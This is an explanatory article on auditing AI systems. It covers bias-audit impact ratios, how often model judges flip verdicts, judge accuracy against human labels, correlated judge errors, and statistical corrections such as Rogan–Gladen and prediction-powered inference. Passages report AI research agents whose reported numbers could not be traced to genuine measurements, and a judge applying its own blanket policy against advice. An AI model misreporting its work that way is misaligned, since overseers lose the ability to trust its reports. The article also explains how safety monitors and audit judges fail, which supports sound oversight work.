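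Jo replaced the pattern with a model judge, after deciding in advance to require at least 95% agreement with human labels. The judge agreed on 62 of 64 cases, and on all 20 real answers that Jo checked by hand. It gave the same labels both times when it scored eight cases twice. This is one narrow task with small samples, and the judge was the same model as the one under study. Jo also asked the judge whether the model had answered before reasoning, but dropped that question because agreement was only 82.8%. Still, the study would have reported badly wrong numbers if Jo had trusted the pattern because it was deterministic.

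### A formula required by law

The central measure in the yearly bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144 is pure arithmetic. The selection rate of a group is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the formula for the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

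If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. For tools that score applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Many readers compare the ratio with 0.8 because US federal agencies, as a rule of thumb, treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a sign of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

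The ratio comes out the same every time it is calculated from the same data, but it covers only part of what people mean by bias. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the audits measure only disparate impact, meaning unequal outcomes between groups, and only for race and gender, not age or disability. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The ratio also doesn't account for whether applicants were qualified, so a tool that picked people by lottery would tend to score close to 1.

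The result also depends on which applicants the auditor counts. The law allows historical data from real use, data pooled from several employers, and artificial test data when there is too little historical data. Suppose an employer had 200 female and 200 male applicants of known sex, and 40 whose sex it did not record. These invented figures give very different ratios:

| Data that the auditor uses | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio for women |
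|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants of known sex | 60 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0.75 |
| The same, pooled with a second employer that selects half of each group | 160 of 400 | 180 of 400 | 0.89 |
| All 40 unknown applicants were women, none selected | 60 of 240 | 80 of 200 | 0.63 |
| All 40 unknown applicants were women, all selected | 100 of 240 | 80 of 200 | 1.04 |

Pooling moves the employer from below four-fifths to well above it, although its own hiring has not changed. The last two rows follow a method that Gerchick and colleagues used to show how much missing data could affect the results. They assigned every unknown applicant to one group and kept the other group's rate fixed, which is why the ratio can exceed 1. On that extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios they could test might be below 0.8. Assuming instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones,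 the share was 28%.

Of 116 audits collected, 83% lacked race or sex information for some applicants. At least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, so its results don't measure how the tool treats anyone. Auditors also disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison in the formula, and as a result 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the legal definition. One vendor nevertheless wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

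A precise formula does not ensure that anyone performs the audit, either. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the responsible agency. The staff also reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which itself conducts these bias audits.

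### Where fixed code is the most accurate option

Deterministic checks are hardest to improve on when the rule is about exactly what the code reads. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. In the study, a language model inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for faults in the instructions, the computing environment or the scoring. It found major faults in 25.7% of tasks overall, but in only 13.2% of mathematics tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks, compared with 42.2% of AI safety tasks. Mathematics tasks usually have numeric answers and deterministic graders, and most of their faults were in unclear instructions. These percentages are rough because the model that inspected the tasks makes mistakes.

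Deterministic checks are most clearly reliable for counting, as with the 200-word limit on performance reviews. Format checks are similarly reliable when the format is what the auditor cares about. A string comparison can establish whether every reply from the pharmacy's assistant includes a fixed warning word for word, but it will reject good paraphrases if the rule only requires the assistant to convey the warning. Wang and colleagues give the example of a test that fails a correct program because its output lacks an invisible line break at the end.

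Auditors should also use code rather than a model judge to check arithmetic, such as whether a ledger balances. For the accounting tasks in ReviveBench, Liu and colleagues stored amounts as whole cents and treated a discrepancy of one cent as a failure. For some circuit designs, they could use software that proves two circuits give the same output for every possible input, so there was no risk of testing too few cases. Someone still has to check that such a proof covers what was intended. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, certifies the formal statement it is given, but not that this statement expresses the intended problem.

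Finally, code is the best way to consult exact records. If the access log is complete, a lookup will correctly show whether the pharmacy's assistant opened a customer's prescription file. The log should come from the pharmacy's systems, not from the assistant's own account of what it did, just as the fluid simulation should not have reported its own error.

Simple records, such as response length, can also reveal mistakes that affect every other score. In Jo's first full run, the model seemed to give the wrong answer less often when it reasoned first. But of the 35 responses with reasoning that gave no recommendation, 31 had hit a limit of 1,024 tokens before the model finished thinking. Jo discovered this by reading the responses, but one line of code comparing each response's length with the limit would have caught it. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the apparent benefit of reasoning disappeared.

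## How much a model judge's verdicts change between runs

An auditor can measure how often a model judge changes its verdict by running it repeatedly on the same saved transcripts. When researchers did this in 2026, some judges changed fewer than one verdict in a hundred, while another gave its most common verdict in fewer than half of its runs on its least consistent question.

### Flip rate

The usual measure of this instability is the flip rate. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines it for a single item as the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict:

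$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{runs that gave the most common verdict}}{\text{all runs}}$$

Yagubyan asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 50 times which of two answers to a writing question was better. It gave the same verdict 39 times, so the flip rate was 1 − 39/50, or 22%.

The share of pairs of runs that disagree can be higher than 22%. If the remaining 11 runs all favoured the other answer, 11 × 39 = 429 of the 1,225 possible pairs disagree, which is 35%. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, defines flip rate as this share of disagreeing pairs, so figures from the two studies are not directly comparable. Yagubyan's overall average of 13.6% would be at least 18% under Ayyagari's definition.

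### Fifty runs on close pairs

Yagubyan used 29 questions in ten categories, from writing to mathematics, each with two good answers. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the answers at temperature 1 and could also declare a tie. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but it varied widely between questions. In the question-by-question results, one judge never changed its verdict on 11 questions and the other never did on 14 (the study's summary table gives lower counts), but each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight questions. The highest flip rate was 56%, on a reasoning question where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict, a tie, came up in only 22 of 50 runs.

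Yagubyan describes the study as a stress test. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and when the judges scored them separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Both judges were small, older models from one company. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the order may have caused some of the flips.

Scores out of 10 were no steadier. A single score had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, while the average gap between the two answers was under 0.4 points.

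Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. Over ten runs per question, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but one question still had a flip rate of 50%. Using ten runs instead of 50 slightly exaggerates the improvement, because fewer runs tend to understate the flip rate when either verdict is about equally likely. A fair coin, for example, has an average flip rate of 38% over ten tosses and 44% over 50.

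Yagubyan also tried a second version of the judge's instructions on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Yagubyan calls the two versions semantically equivalent, but they differ in more than wording, because only one included an instruction to think step by step. An auditor who wants others to reproduce a finding should publish the exact prompt.

### Yes/no questions in a workplace audit

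Shergadwala's study of two workplace writing tools found that the verdicts almost never changed between runs. Four judges of very different sizes, all at temperature zero, answered yes/no questions about 320 texts, 90 times each. On average, more than 99% of runs gave the same answer, which is a flip rate below 1% by Yagubyan's definition.

Verdicts were slightly more consistent on questions about tone than on questions with a checkable answer. For the tool that writes career statements, agreement averaged 99.99% on tone questions, such as whether the text is motivational, and 99.30% on checkable ones, such as whether it names at least two of the worker's skills. The smallest class of judge showed the clearest weakness, with agreement falling to 88.6% on a question that combined several conditions.

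Some of this stability probably comes from easy cases. The models that wrote the texts had instructions to follow these same rules, and they usually did. On whether a headline starts with an active verb, the judges' agreement between runs was 99.8%, but their chance-corrected agreement, a version of kappa, was only 0.52. Shergadwala reasonably treats the low kappa as a statistical artefact of lopsided answers, but lopsided answers also suggest that the judges saw few borderline texts.

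### Same verdict, different reasons

Each judge also had to justify its answers, and the justifications changed much more than the verdicts. To measure this, Shergadwala first used code to reduce each justification to its core. For a question about length, the code extracted the number of words the judge said it had counted. For a question about exact wording, it extracted the quoted phrase, and for a question about tone, it kept the main words of the judge's claim. A small language model then turned each extract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering program grouped the extracts whose lists nearly matched. The stability score is the share of runs in the largest group:

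$$R = \frac{\text{runs in the largest group}}{\text{all runs}}$$

Suppose a model judge finds in all ten runs that a review is within 200 words. It counts 185 words in three runs, 192 in two, and a different number in each of the other five. If stability is the share of runs that give the most common answer, the verdict is 100% stable but the word count behind it is 30% stable.

The stability of the judge's reasons was 19% for the 200-word limit on performance reviews. It was above 90% when the judge had to find specific items in the text, such as project examples, and ranged from 35% to 83% for subjective criteria.

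The low scores have different causes. A text has only one word count under a given counting rule, so a judge that gives many different counts is mostly making them up. But two runs that cite different phrases as evidence of an "action-oriented" tone may both be right. Shergadwala also set the clustering program strictly enough to separate 155 from 156, and at that setting it may treat two wordings of one reason as two reasons. The subjective scores therefore probably overstate how much the judges' reasons changed.

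A judge's reasons matter when someone contests a finding. If the supplier of the pharmacy's assistant asks why the judge flagged a conversation, the auditor has to point to a sentence in it. If one run cites "take two of the white ones" and the next cites a harmless remark about storage, the supplier can fairly ask which one the finding was based on. A false reason can also discredit a correct verdict. For example, anyone can count the words in a review and see that the judge's count is wrong. A false reason can also mislead a human reviewer who relies on it instead of rereading the text. Shergadwala calls the result a "corrupted" audit trail.

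Even a reason that stays the same between runs may not explain how the model reached its verdict. The auditor should therefore use the reason to find the cited passage, then check that passage against the rule.

### Why the two studies disagree

Temperature explains part of the difference, since Yagubyan's main experiment used a temperature of 1 and Shergadwala used zero. But even at zero, Yagubyan's judges had flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9%, compared with less than 1% in the workplace audit. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in what the judges had to decide.

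When two answers both deserve about nine out of ten, a judge may assign nearly equal probabilities to the two verdicts, so a small disturbance can change which one it gives. A small error is usually less likely to change the verdict on a narrow yes/no question. If a judge miscounts a 120-word review by 30 words, its count is still within a 200-word limit, so the count can vary between runs without changing the verdict.

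Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, directly tested the effect of closeness between answers. For each of 650 questions, they collected six answers from models of widely varying ability and six from a single model. The judges' inconsistency roughly tripled on the single model's answers, which were closer, and even the best judges were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Feng and colleagues measured inconsistency by swapping the order of the answers, not by repeating the same request, so their rates are not flip rates. Inconsistency fell by 16% when the judge first wrote explicit criteria for the question.

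The answer format also affects a model judge's verdict. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model rated the similarity of two sentences at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

The judge for the pharmacy's rule against dosing advice answers a yes/no question on a fairly narrow criterion, so it should behave more like Shergadwala's judge than Yagubyan's. Some transcripts will still be unclear, such as one where the assistant says "the usual amount is fine". An auditor has to measure the flip rate on the audit's own transcripts and can't borrow one from either study.

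### Newer judges with fixed versions

Ayyagari ran three popular benchmarks ten times with four newer judges, at temperature zero and with fixed model versions. On the two benchmarks that compare pairs of answers, flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model from the same company. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5%. A newer version is not necessarily steadier either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 flipped less often than Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark and more often on another.

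The flips were again concentrated in a few items. On items where Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at all, about 40% of its pairs of runs disagreed, so roughly one item in eight accounted for all of its flips. Closeness may have mattered here too. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 2.9% in a pilot that compared two sibling Google models, but 0.13% in the full experiment, which compared ten models with an older version of GPT-4. Ayyagari also changed the verdict format between the two, so closeness may not fully explain the difference.

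In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 16 judges three to five times at temperature zero. Test–retest reliability, which measures how well a judge agrees with itself (1 is perfect), averaged 0.94 on a benchmark of everyday questions and 0.91 on a harder one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.98 on both. These results may not carry over to normal use, because the researchers switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it.

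They also disabled response caching, which returns a stored answer to a repeated request and so makes a judge look perfectly stable without testing it. Ayyagari took no steps to prevent caching, and so treats the measured flip rates as lower bounds.

Individual verdicts changed more than overall results did. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the same models ranked at the top in all ten runs. With the two Sonnet judges, the models in the top three or top five changed in about half of the pairs of runs.

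For yes/no verdicts, an auditor can work out how much the total will move. If $d$ is the flip rate by Ayyagari's definition, runs are independent, and there are $N$ transcripts, the standard deviation of the number of flags is

$$\sqrt{\frac{N d}{2}}$$

A transcript that the judge flags with probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the flag count, and two runs disagree on it with probability $2p(1-p)$. By the earlier rule for variances, the variance of the count is therefore half the expected number of disagreements. With 1,000 transcripts and a flip rate of 5%, the standard deviation is 5 flags, or half a percentage point. The pharmacy judge's change from 84 flags on one run to 79 on the next would be ordinary.

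Half a point of variation is also only about half the standard error from sampling 1,000 conversations. Ayyagari similarly found that uncertainty about the order of neighbouring models came mainly from the limited sample of questions. The judge's variation is often the smaller concern for a reported rate, unless the rate is close to a threshold. However, a stable total doesn't help resolve a dispute about one transcript.

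### Agents that audit whole folders

Some model judges are now agents that open files and check a report against the underlying records. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-analysed one benchmark of this kind in *Beyond fabrication*. AI agents did scientific research, and another model, GPT-6-Astra, audited the results. GPT-6-Astra examined each of 135 research folders four times against pass/fail criteria, such as whether the paper's numbers could be traced to recorded results.

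All four runs agreed on 90% of the criteria. The overall integrity verdict changed between runs for only 11 of the 135 folders, even though a folder had to satisfy every integrity criterion to pass. The 114 folders that failed each missed about four criteria, so a change in one criterion usually left the overall verdict the same. Still, 11 unstable verdicts is quite a lot compared with the 21 folders that passed. An audit of better systems might well produce more unstable verdicts, because more folders would be one criterion away from a different result.

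Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, audit 30 of the folders. Its verdicts matched between runs on 98–100% of the criteria, although they checked this on only four folders. But it passed 12 of the 30, while the first judge passed 6, a difference that repeating either judge would not have revealed. The two judges also used different software to read the files, so the model may not be the only cause of the difference.

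### How many runs a majority vote needs

How much a majority vote reduces this instability depends on how evenly the judge is split. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, each run is independent, and a single run gives the judge's more common verdict with probability $p$. For an odd number of runs $k$, the chance that the majority gives that verdict is

$$P = \sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i} p^i (1-p)^{k-i}$$

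The sum is the probability that more than half of the runs agree with the common verdict. For five runs at $p = 0.86$, the probability is 0.47 that all five agree, 0.38 that exactly four do and 0.12 that exactly three do, or about 98% in total.

| Chance that one run gives the common verdict | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 95% | 98% | more than 99% |
| 72% | 81% | 86% | 94% |
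| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs is most reliable when the runs already mostly agree, which is when the auditor needs it least. If a judge gives its more common verdict in 60% of runs, a vote over eleven runs returns that verdict only about three times in four, and raising that to 95% would take roughly 65 runs.

A single run in Yagubyan's study matched the majority of all 50 runs about 87% of the time. According to the table, three runs should have been enough to reach 95%, but Yagubyan needed 11 because the 87% is an average over very stable and very unstable questions. Suppose the judge always gives the same verdict on half of the questions, and gives its most common verdict 72% of the time on the other half. A single run then matches the most common verdict 86% of the time overall, but five runs raise this only to 93%, because the extra runs help only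 on the unstable half, and five are too few there. In Yagubyan's data, questions with average flip rates below 10% needed 3 runs to reach 95%, while for the rest even 50 were not enough.

On some questions, a model judge may have no stable majority verdict. GPT-4o-mini split 27 to 23 on one coding question and one mathematics question, which could easily happen by chance. Reporting the majority as the judge's verdict would overstate the certainty, so the auditor would do better to report the result as undecided.

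Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and a published confidence interval for the flip rate. Yagubyan suggests running every item 5 to 10 times, then borderline items 20 to 50 times, and marking an item as uncertain if its flip rate exceeds 20%. This avoids extra runs on clear items but gives the auditor more discretion over when to stop, so the auditor should write down the number of runs and the rule for extending them before the first run. The auditor can then send the uncertain transcripts to a human reader and publish how many there were.

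## How often model judges are wrong, and how to correct for it

Auditors need human labels on the same material to measure how often a judge is wrong, because a judge with a low flip rate can still be inaccurate. Researchers who collected such labels have found some judges that do barely better than chance and others that almost never raise a false alarm.

### Stable scores that people disagree with

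Tiwari's September 2026 study of two small judges shows how much consistency and accuracy can differ. The judges gave each of 300 answers a score out of 100. The answers came from GPT-2, an old and very small language model, and covered facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. The nine human raters agreed very closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

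| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |

The steadier judge was less accurate. Subtracting LLaMA's average excess of about 23 points from each score would correct the average but not change the correlation with human scores, so LLaMA's scores would still account for only about 8% of the variation in the human scores. The two judges' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than either set did with human scores, so an auditor who used one judge to check the other would have been falsely reassured.

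Stronger judges may do much better, but their consistency would not be the evidence for it.

### Near chance on unfamiliar material

Developers usually validate safety judges on a fixed set of human-labelled examples, where agreement tends to be high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) instead tested four such judges on outputs from adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. People labelled 6,642 outputs from four models on a five-point scale, from outright refusal to full compliance, and the researchers counted the top three levels as harmful.

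The judges' average accuracy was below 60% on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. One judge's accuracy was 45% on one model's outputs and 58% on another's, with the same testing method. Moving the cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" didn't help much, because the judges' scores hardly separated the two groups.

To correct for these errors, the researchers multiplied each method's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that were right. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported rate had the lowest adjusted rate. The adjustment removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful outputs that the judge missed.

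The coin-flip result applies more narrowly than the title suggests. All four judges were classifiers trained to sort text into harmful and harmless, while the pharmacy's judge is a general model that follows written criteria. The labellers also counted an output as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when its information was wrong, so a judge using a stricter definition would disagree with them for that reason alone.

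More importantly, people labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful. They agreed with that judge on 1,437 of the 6,642, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). This selection left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Suppose a judge labels 9,000 obvious refusals correctly, but is right on only half of 500 harmful outputs and half of 500 harmless ones that are hard to tell apart from them. A validation study could truthfully report 95% accuracy, but an auditor who relied on the judge's flags would find that half of them were wrong.

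General-purpose judges have a related problem with rules that leave room for interpretation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on responses about violence and responses that offered advice in regulated fields such as finance. The judges were more consistent on violence. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice responses unsafe, on the grounds that an AI system should not give such advice at all. The study had no human labels, so it measured disagreement, not error. Medicine is also a regulated field, so if an auditor asks only whether the pharmacy assistant's reply is "safe", each judge may apply its own policy on medical advice.

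### Auditors that trace a number to its source

Judges have done better where they could check a claim against records. In *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), AI agents re-ran experiments from machine learning papers, and two audit agents, Codex and Claude, checked whether each reported number came from a genuine measurement. One part of the audit proposed violations, citing the code or log as evidence, and another part tried to refute them. A panel examined the cases that remained contested.

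Two people reviewed 818 of the outcomes, including ones that neither auditor had flagged, and found 39 invalid.

| | Codex | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid results caught, of 39 | 31 (79.5%) | 24 (61.5%) |
| Valid results wrongly flagged, of 779 | 4 (0.5%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of flags that were right | 88.6% | 85.7% |

Codex would have reported an invalid rate of 4.3%, compared with the reviewers' 4.8%. That is a good result, but with only 39 invalid cases, Codex's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 89%. The real uncertainty is larger because the 818 outcomes came from only eight papers.

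The two auditors also disagreed on the full benchmark. When Claude Opus 5 worked from the papers' original code, 961 of its results matched the expected numbers. The Codex auditor rejected 43 of those, and the Claude auditor rejected none. The Claude auditor was judging a model from its own family, but it isn't possible to tell from these counts whether that affected its verdicts.

In *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 graded 396 attempts to reproduce papers, and human graders scored the same attempts without seeing its grades. The judge's F1 score against the human verdicts on whether an attempt had succeeded was 0.82. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number, with a maximum of 1. The ReproBridge auditors have F1 scores of about 0.84 and 0.72. An auditor can't use F1 to correct a reported rate, because specificity can't be calculated from it.

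### Nine judges, about two votes

Taking the majority verdict of several different models works well for cancelling out errors if the models make unrelated mistakes. However, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that nine frontier judges are equivalent to about two independent votes, a figure repeated in Gupta and Joshi's survey.

Kohli gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Kohli then measured how strongly the judges' errors coincided. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$ between their errors, the effective number of independent judges is

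$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent judges. As the number of judges $k$ grows, this equivalent number approaches $1/\bar{\phi}$, where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation, so even a hundred such judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points, but picking the best judge requires human labels. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Using one model per company didn't help. The most strongly correlated pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro,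 came from different companies.

Ambiguous pairs could be part of the explanation, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. But on pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the nine judges were still worth only about 2.7.

Newer models are more accurate and share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons between a better and a worse answer. The models averaged 92% accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, averaged 63% accuracy and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges in the main experiment. The three frontier models were still the better panel, with a majority vote that was right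 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten weaker judges.

Hossain and colleagues stress that the effective number of votes describes how much independent information the votes contain and doesn't predict the accuracy of the majority. It matters most when an auditor calculates a margin of error. Ten judges that each score 100 items produce 1,000 votes, but treating these as 1,000 independent observations exaggerates the certainty. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, this mistake made a difference appear statistically significant when it was not.

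### Correcting a reported rate

If an auditor knows how often a check errs in each direction, a little algebra removes the bias from the reported rate. Solving the earlier formula for the reported rate, $r = Se \cdot \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$, for the true rate $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges.

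In the pharmacy example, the judge reported 11.7% with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97:

$$\frac{0.117 + 0.97 - 1}{0.90 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.087}{0.87} = 10\%$$

The keyword check reported 6.9%, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99:

$$\frac{0.069 + 0.99 - 1}{0.60 + 0.99 - 1} = \frac{0.059}{0.59} = 10\%$$

After correction, the judge and the keyword check both give the true rate, and most of the accuracy advantage that looked decisive in the judge's raw figures disappears. The judge keeps some advantage because dividing by the denominator multiplies random error in the reported rate by 1.15 for the judge and 1.7 for the keyword check. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that flags harmless transcripts at the same rate as violations, in which case no correction is possible.

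Correcting the rate leaves the individual verdicts unchanged. The judge's 117 flags still include 27 harmless conversations and omit 10 violations. If the supplier asks which conversations broke the rule, someone has to read them.

The arithmetic above also assumes that the auditor knows the error rates exactly, when in practice they come from a limited number of human labels. Suppose pharmacists label another 400 randomly chosen conversations and find about 40 violations. The estimate of sensitivity then rests on 40 cases. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

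$$\frac{1}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of transcripts that the judge scored, $m_0$ is the number of labelled harmless transcripts, and $m_1$ is the number of labelled violations. The first term in the brackets comes from sampling the transcripts, and the other two come from estimating the specificity and the sensitivity.

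For the pharmacy's judge, the corrected 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.9% to 13.1%. It includes the 8% limit, so it doesn't establish a breach. An ordinary interval around the raw 11.7% would run from 9.7% to 13.7%, entirely above the limit, but it would include only the uncertainty from the sample and leave out the uncertainty about the judge.

In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, but they can be wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points on real comparisons between chatbots.

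### Error rates that shift

The correction still works if violations are more common among the labelled transcripts than among the rest, so an auditor can deliberately collect extra violations to label. But the check's error rates on violations and on harmless transcripts must be the same in both groups. A new version of the assistant can change these rates. If it starts writing "two tablets" instead of "50 mg", for example, the keyword check's sensitivity might halve to 0.30. The check would then flag 3.9% of transcripts, and correcting with the old error rates would give an estimate of 4.9%, while the true rate was still 10%.

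A model judge's accuracy can also vary with the strength of the model it evaluates. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a correction can make a judge's error worse when it uses one set of error rates for two systems. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that firmly excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen), so no single set of rates described both models.

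An auditor can avoid most of this by labelling outputs from the system and version being audited. That costs more because last year's labels are no longer enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

Once those fresh labels exist, there is often a better way to use them. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 as a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. For a violation rate it takes the form

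$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat{r}_{\text{rest}} - \hat{r}_{\text{labelled}})$$

The first term is the violation rate that people found in the labelled sample. The bracket is the difference between the judge's reported rate on the remaining transcripts and its rate on the labelled ones. In the original version, $\lambda$ is 1.

Suppose the pharmacists find violations in 11% of their 400 conversations. The judge flags 12.5% of the same 400 and 11.7% of the other 1,000. The estimate is 11 + (11.7 − 12.5) = 10.2%. The judge's lower rate on the larger group suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain slightly too many violations, so the estimate moves down. The judge's tendency to over-report affects both of its rates equally, so it cancels out in the subtraction, and the auditor doesn't need to work out the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

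A refinement called PPI++ uses the $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance of the estimate. If the judge's verdicts carry no information, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the one given by the human labels alone. A poor judge therefore barely worsens the estimate, whereas it makes the Rogan–Gladen correction very unstable.

For the invented pharmacy data, with 400 labels and a true rate of 10%, the standard formulas give these 95% margins of error, in percentage points:

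| Method | Judge scores 1,000 conversations | Keyword check scores 1,000 | Judge scores 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.9 | ±2.9 | ±2.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.1 | ±4.0 | ±2.1 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | ±2.7 | ±2.7 | ±1.9 |
| PPI++ | ±2.1 | ±2.4 | ±1.7 |

With only 1,000 conversations, the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the judge and using the pharmacists' labels. This can also happen with real judges. Lee and colleagues tested seven on a benchmark of chatbot comparisons, and even with unlimited text to score, none gave a corrected estimate with lower variance than human labels alone. A small OpenAI model did on an easier benchmark.

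The choice of instrument matters little here. With PPI++, the margin of error is 2.1 points for the judge and 2.4 for the keyword check, because most of the precision comes from the human labels in both cases. An auditor who needs only a rate and can collect a few hundred fresh labels could use the keyword check and lose little precision.

Having the judge score all 50,000 logged conversations helps more. The PPI++ interval then runs from 8.3% to 11.7%, which is now entirely above the 8% threshold. Reaching the same precision without the judge would take about 1,150 human labels. Not every judge can save this much labour. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this type can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

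Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled conversations to be a random sample of the same material as the rest. If the auditor deliberately adds violations to the labelled set, this biases the basic version but not the Rogan–Gladen correction. Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so if the pharmacists misread a type of reply, the corrected rate will include their mistake. A weak enough judge can still make the corrected estimate wrong. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true lead of 4.8.

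Fiedler therefore recommends that reports give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, each with an interval, alongside any corrected figure. A report should also state whether the rate is raw or corrected, how many labels it rests on, whether those labels came from the system under test, and which sources of randomness the interval covers. In the pharmacy example, an insurer could then check whether the range includes 8%, whereas the raw reports gave only a single figure, 11.7% or 6.9%. If J is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the method that gives the most favourable answer.

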